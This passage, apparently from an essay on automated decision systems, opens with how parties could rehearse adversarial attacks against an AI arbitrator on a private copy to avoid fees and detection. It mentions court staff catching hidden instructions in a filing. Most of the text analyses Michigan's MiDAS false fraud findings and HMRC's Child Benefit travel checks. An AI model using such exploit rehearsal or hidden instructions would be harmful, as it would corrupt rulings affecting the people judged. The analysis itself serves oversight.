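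The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. The team's expert needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the newer cyclic attacks by hand at 512 visits. If each attempt were an arbitration with the AI Arbitrator's $2,500 filing fee, 20 failures would cost $50,000 and leave a record that the operator could notice. But another cyclic attack succeeded on the expert's third attempt, at 4,096 visits. A party that rehearses on a private copy also avoids both the fees and the record. Fees and penalties therefore protect an operator best when its system is hard to imitate.

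Quick repair also doesn't correct cases already decided. A Go program can lose a hundred games before its developer fixes the weakness, and nobody is worse off. An adjudicator's operator would have to find and reopen the affected rulings or payments, which requires complete records and a legal power to correct old decisions.

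## Michigan's unemployment system: when monitoring accuses the innocent

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had to reopen old decisions on a large scale because of errors in its own fraud detection, not because someone had exploited the system. In October 2013 it launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched the records of people who had claimed unemployment benefits, automatically issued fraud findings and began collecting penalties. The agency turned off the automatic findings in August 2015. It later reviewed more than 60,000 fraud findings and reversed about 70% of them.

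MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed sequences of rules that the agency had written, and was not a language model. But most of the harm came from what the agency allowed a flag to do, and a more sophisticated detector with the same powers could cause the same harm.

### From a mismatch to a penalty

The fullest account of the process is in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants. When employers' wage records conflicted with a benefit claim, MiDAS automatically sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper. If they missed the deadline, the logic tree recorded that they had intentionally committed fraud. Some of the multiple-choice options led to the same finding, even if the claimant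 denied giving false information on purpose. The program had no means of determining intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

MiDAS then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment with interest. The agency could then take the claimant's tax refunds and, if these did not cover the debt, part of their wages.

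Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she no longer had much reason to check. A year later, because she had not replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails, so she had some chance to learn of the accusation, but ignoring emails about an old claim is not evidence that she lied in it.

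An invented example shows how little a missed deadline reveals. Suppose that MiDAS flags 1,000 people, 150 of whom cheated, and that 60% of cheats and honest people alike fail to answer. The default rule finds 90 cheats and 510 honest people guilty, so its precision is

90 / (90 + 510) = 15%.

That is also the share of cheats among the people originally flagged, so the questionnaire adds no information. If deliberate cheats watch their accounts more closely than honest people who have gone back to work, precision will be lower than that share.

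### The averaging error

Some of the mismatches were not real. MiDAS had quarterly income figures, but entitlement to benefits depends on weekly earnings, so a formula divided each person's income for the quarter equally among its weeks. An earlier ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, calls this "income-spreading".

Suppose that a person earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses the job. The formula gives

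$6,500 / 13 = $500 per week.

In fact the person earned about $1,083 in each of the first six weeks and nothing in the other seven. If they claim $300 a week for those seven weeks and truthfully report no earnings, they seem to be hiding $500 a week. If earning $500 a week rules out any benefit, the apparent overpayment is 7 × $300 = $2,100. A fourfold penalty adds $8,400, so the claimant appears to owe $10,500.

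Someone who earned $500 a week for all 13 weeks, and hid those earnings while claiming benefits for seven of them, would have the same quarterly total. The total is therefore a good reason to ask for weekly payslips, but it can't show which of the two is cheating. CSG, a consulting company that advised the agency, had recommended averaging only when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. Even then, averaging gives the wrong weekly earnings for anyone who lost a job partway through a quarter, as many claimants do.

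### How many findings were wrong

The widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 findings, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The final figures are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Fraud allegations from the MiDAS period involved 49,910 people, some of them more than once. Claimants had already taken 4,955 cases through appeals, and the agency reviewed the rest:

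| | Decided by computer alone | Also referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed | about 34,200 | about 9,900 |

The review overturned almost six computer-only findings for each one it upheld. It upheld a much larger share of the investigators' findings, but their involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the computer may have referred stronger cases to them.

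The agency's division between the two groups is also uncertain. Three months earlier, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it had counted just over 20,000 computer-only cases and about 28,000 with some staff involvement. It did not explain the change. The court record suggests why the cases were hard to classify. Staff who made fraud decisions used the same logic trees as the computer. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, but the log marked each step as automatic, and the steps took place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

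According to the agency, in most of the cases where a fraud finding was reversed, the claimant had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the agency had assigned quarterly wages to the wrong weeks. On this account, MiDAS often identified a real overpayment but wrongly labelled it fraud. The agency was judging its own past work, so it had a reason to stress the overpayments, but it had little reason to exaggerate the number of false accusations.

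A state audit found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they heard on appeal, compared with 21% of the agency's decisions in other disputes, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% included cases that judges modified or sent back, so not all were clear errors, and people with strong defences may have been the most likely to appeal. Still, such a low rate should have prompted an immediate check of the system. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 cases in April 2015, which delayed both the claimants' hearings and the evidence that the system was failing.

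By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that a court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, ending a class action that began in 2015. That is about $6,700 each before any legal fees. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) quotes the judge congratulating the lawyers on full compensation for everyone they could represent within limits set by the state's Supreme Court, but the accusations had affected many more people.

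### The missing safeguards

The agency could have tested MiDAS on old claims that staff had already investigated and found honest, including some from people who lost a job mid-quarter. A few of those mid-quarter claims would have exposed the averaging error. The agency could also have checked new findings by hand before sending any demands. Since 85% of the findings were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have contained about 17 mistakes.

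A 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan records that Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, advised against using the logic trees for fraud because a fraud finding needed substantial evidence. The agency kept them. Its director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, ordered the shutdown only after staff reported that the system was finding fraud too often.

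CSG had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions and examiners make them. That would have been safer than what the agency built, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they rejected a recommendation, which would have given busy examiners a reason to agree. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to make fraud findings because they seemed too punitive.

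A person who applies the same rules to the same data will repeat most of the computer's mistakes. After Michigan's automated system was shut down, a lawyer told Metro Times that staff were still applying many of its abusive standards by hand. Reviewers need the power to reject a flag and new evidence to judge it by, such as weekly pay records from the employer. Brazilian court staff could look at the filing itself when they confirmed hidden instructions.

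People accused of fraud need notice that reaches them. CSG had recommended that the questionnaire state clearly that it concerned fraud and how much the claimant might owe, but the agency's new form did neither. It also left out the facts behind the accusation and the warning that silence would count as fraud. The agency sent Mendyk's questionnaires to her old address. The post office returned several of the agency's letters, but the agency still took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages.

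Mendyk was not clearly innocent. She was responsible for keeping her address up to date, and she admitted reporting the wrong wages, though by mistake. In 2017 she signed a court settlement in which she admitted fraud. Even so, a returned letter shows that the notice was not delivered. The agency could have programmed MiDAS to pause the case at that point until a person had found the claimant.

The 30-day appeal period gave some protection to claimants who knew about it. But the notices didn't mention that a claimant with a good reason could appeal late, and many people learned of the finding only after the deadline. The notices also announced the end of benefits on any active claim, so a person could lose current income before a hearing. Pausing penalties until the agency has reached the claimant and decided any appeal would delay collection from people who did cheat, but that is a small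 harm compared with taking rent money from someone who did nothing wrong.

The courts have not settled how much of this the US Constitution requires. The 2021 ruling found the questionnaires inadequate because they didn't properly describe the alleged wrongdoing. But in 2023 a federal appeals court granted two supervisors immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. It reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before losing any money, and that no earlier case clearly prohibited this procedure. It didn't decide whether the forms were constitutional. The court had taken a stricter view earlier in the case, when the claim was that the agency had stopped current benefits without proper notice or a hearing.

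### The agency's defence and later changes

A spokeswoman for the agency told Northern Express that MiDAS was supposed to find fraud so that staff would have more time to help eligible people. Moffet-Massey testified that automatic fraud decisions were unprecedented and that staff had no reason to think federal rules prohibited them. But in September 2015 the US Department of Labor told the agency that a fraud finding needed a complete investigation, with an opportunity to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system could not make one. The agency argued that the rules contained no such limit, but in November the department formally found that the agency had broken them.

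Michigan has since prohibited fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. In a 2017 court settlement, the state also agreed to suspend collections under the automated system and review its findings. The agency set up an investigations division and began rewriting its letters. It has now replaced its claims website with a platform called MiUI, according to CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*. FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment law changes in effect* reports that rules that took effect in July 2026 changed the appeals process and made hardship waivers easier to seek.

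The agency later made the opposite mistake, paying more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including some by people in prison, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). These payments don't justify bringing back automatic accusations. A computer can compare claims with prison records and pass the matches to staff, who can confirm the person's identity before stopping a payment.

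### British Child Benefit in 2025 and 2026

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, recently made some of the same mistakes but corrected them much faster. It pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and people who move abroad often don't report the move. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC used travel records to look for them. These records can include passengers who booked a flight and never took it.

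In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain. This removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. The claimant was ineligible in 61% of the enquiries HMRC opened.

For the first full rollout, from August 2025, HMRC used temporary staff instead. It considered the payroll check too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry and, for trips to most European countries, sent people a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The search also covered five years of travel instead of one. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland appeared never to have returned.

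HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries before it stopped at the end of October. Its chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee in September that about 14,400 of the claimants were eligible and 9,300, or 39%, were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants were eligible.

Skipping the payroll check explains only part of the fall in precision. Had HMRC opened an enquiry for every match in the pilot, including the 12% it removed, precision would have been about

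0.88 × 61% ≈ 54%,

which is still well above 39%. HMRC attributes the rest of the gap to its decision, once complaints began, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. If so, either some ineligible people talked their way through, or the pilot had cut off eligible people who could not produce the right papers. HMRC could find out which by asking a random sample of the callers for documents. The longer search period may also have brought in more people who had long since returned.

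Unlike MiDAS, HMRC's process did not automatically treat people as fraudsters or demand several times the overpayment. HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks of problems emerging, whereas Michigan's automatic decisions ran for 22 months. HMRC also restored the payroll check and backdated the payments of eligible claimants. But it had no single senior official responsible for the project, did not formally assess the risks of the changes and could not tell the auditors how long eligible people had waited on average for their money. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

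HMRC restarted in March 2026. It now runs the payroll check first, opens at most 50 new cases a week and gives claimants a month to respond before it suspends payments. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, nearly half of which found an ineligible claimant. That share could still change a great deal, as it did in the first rollout, when it rose from 8% of the cases closed by November to 41% by February.
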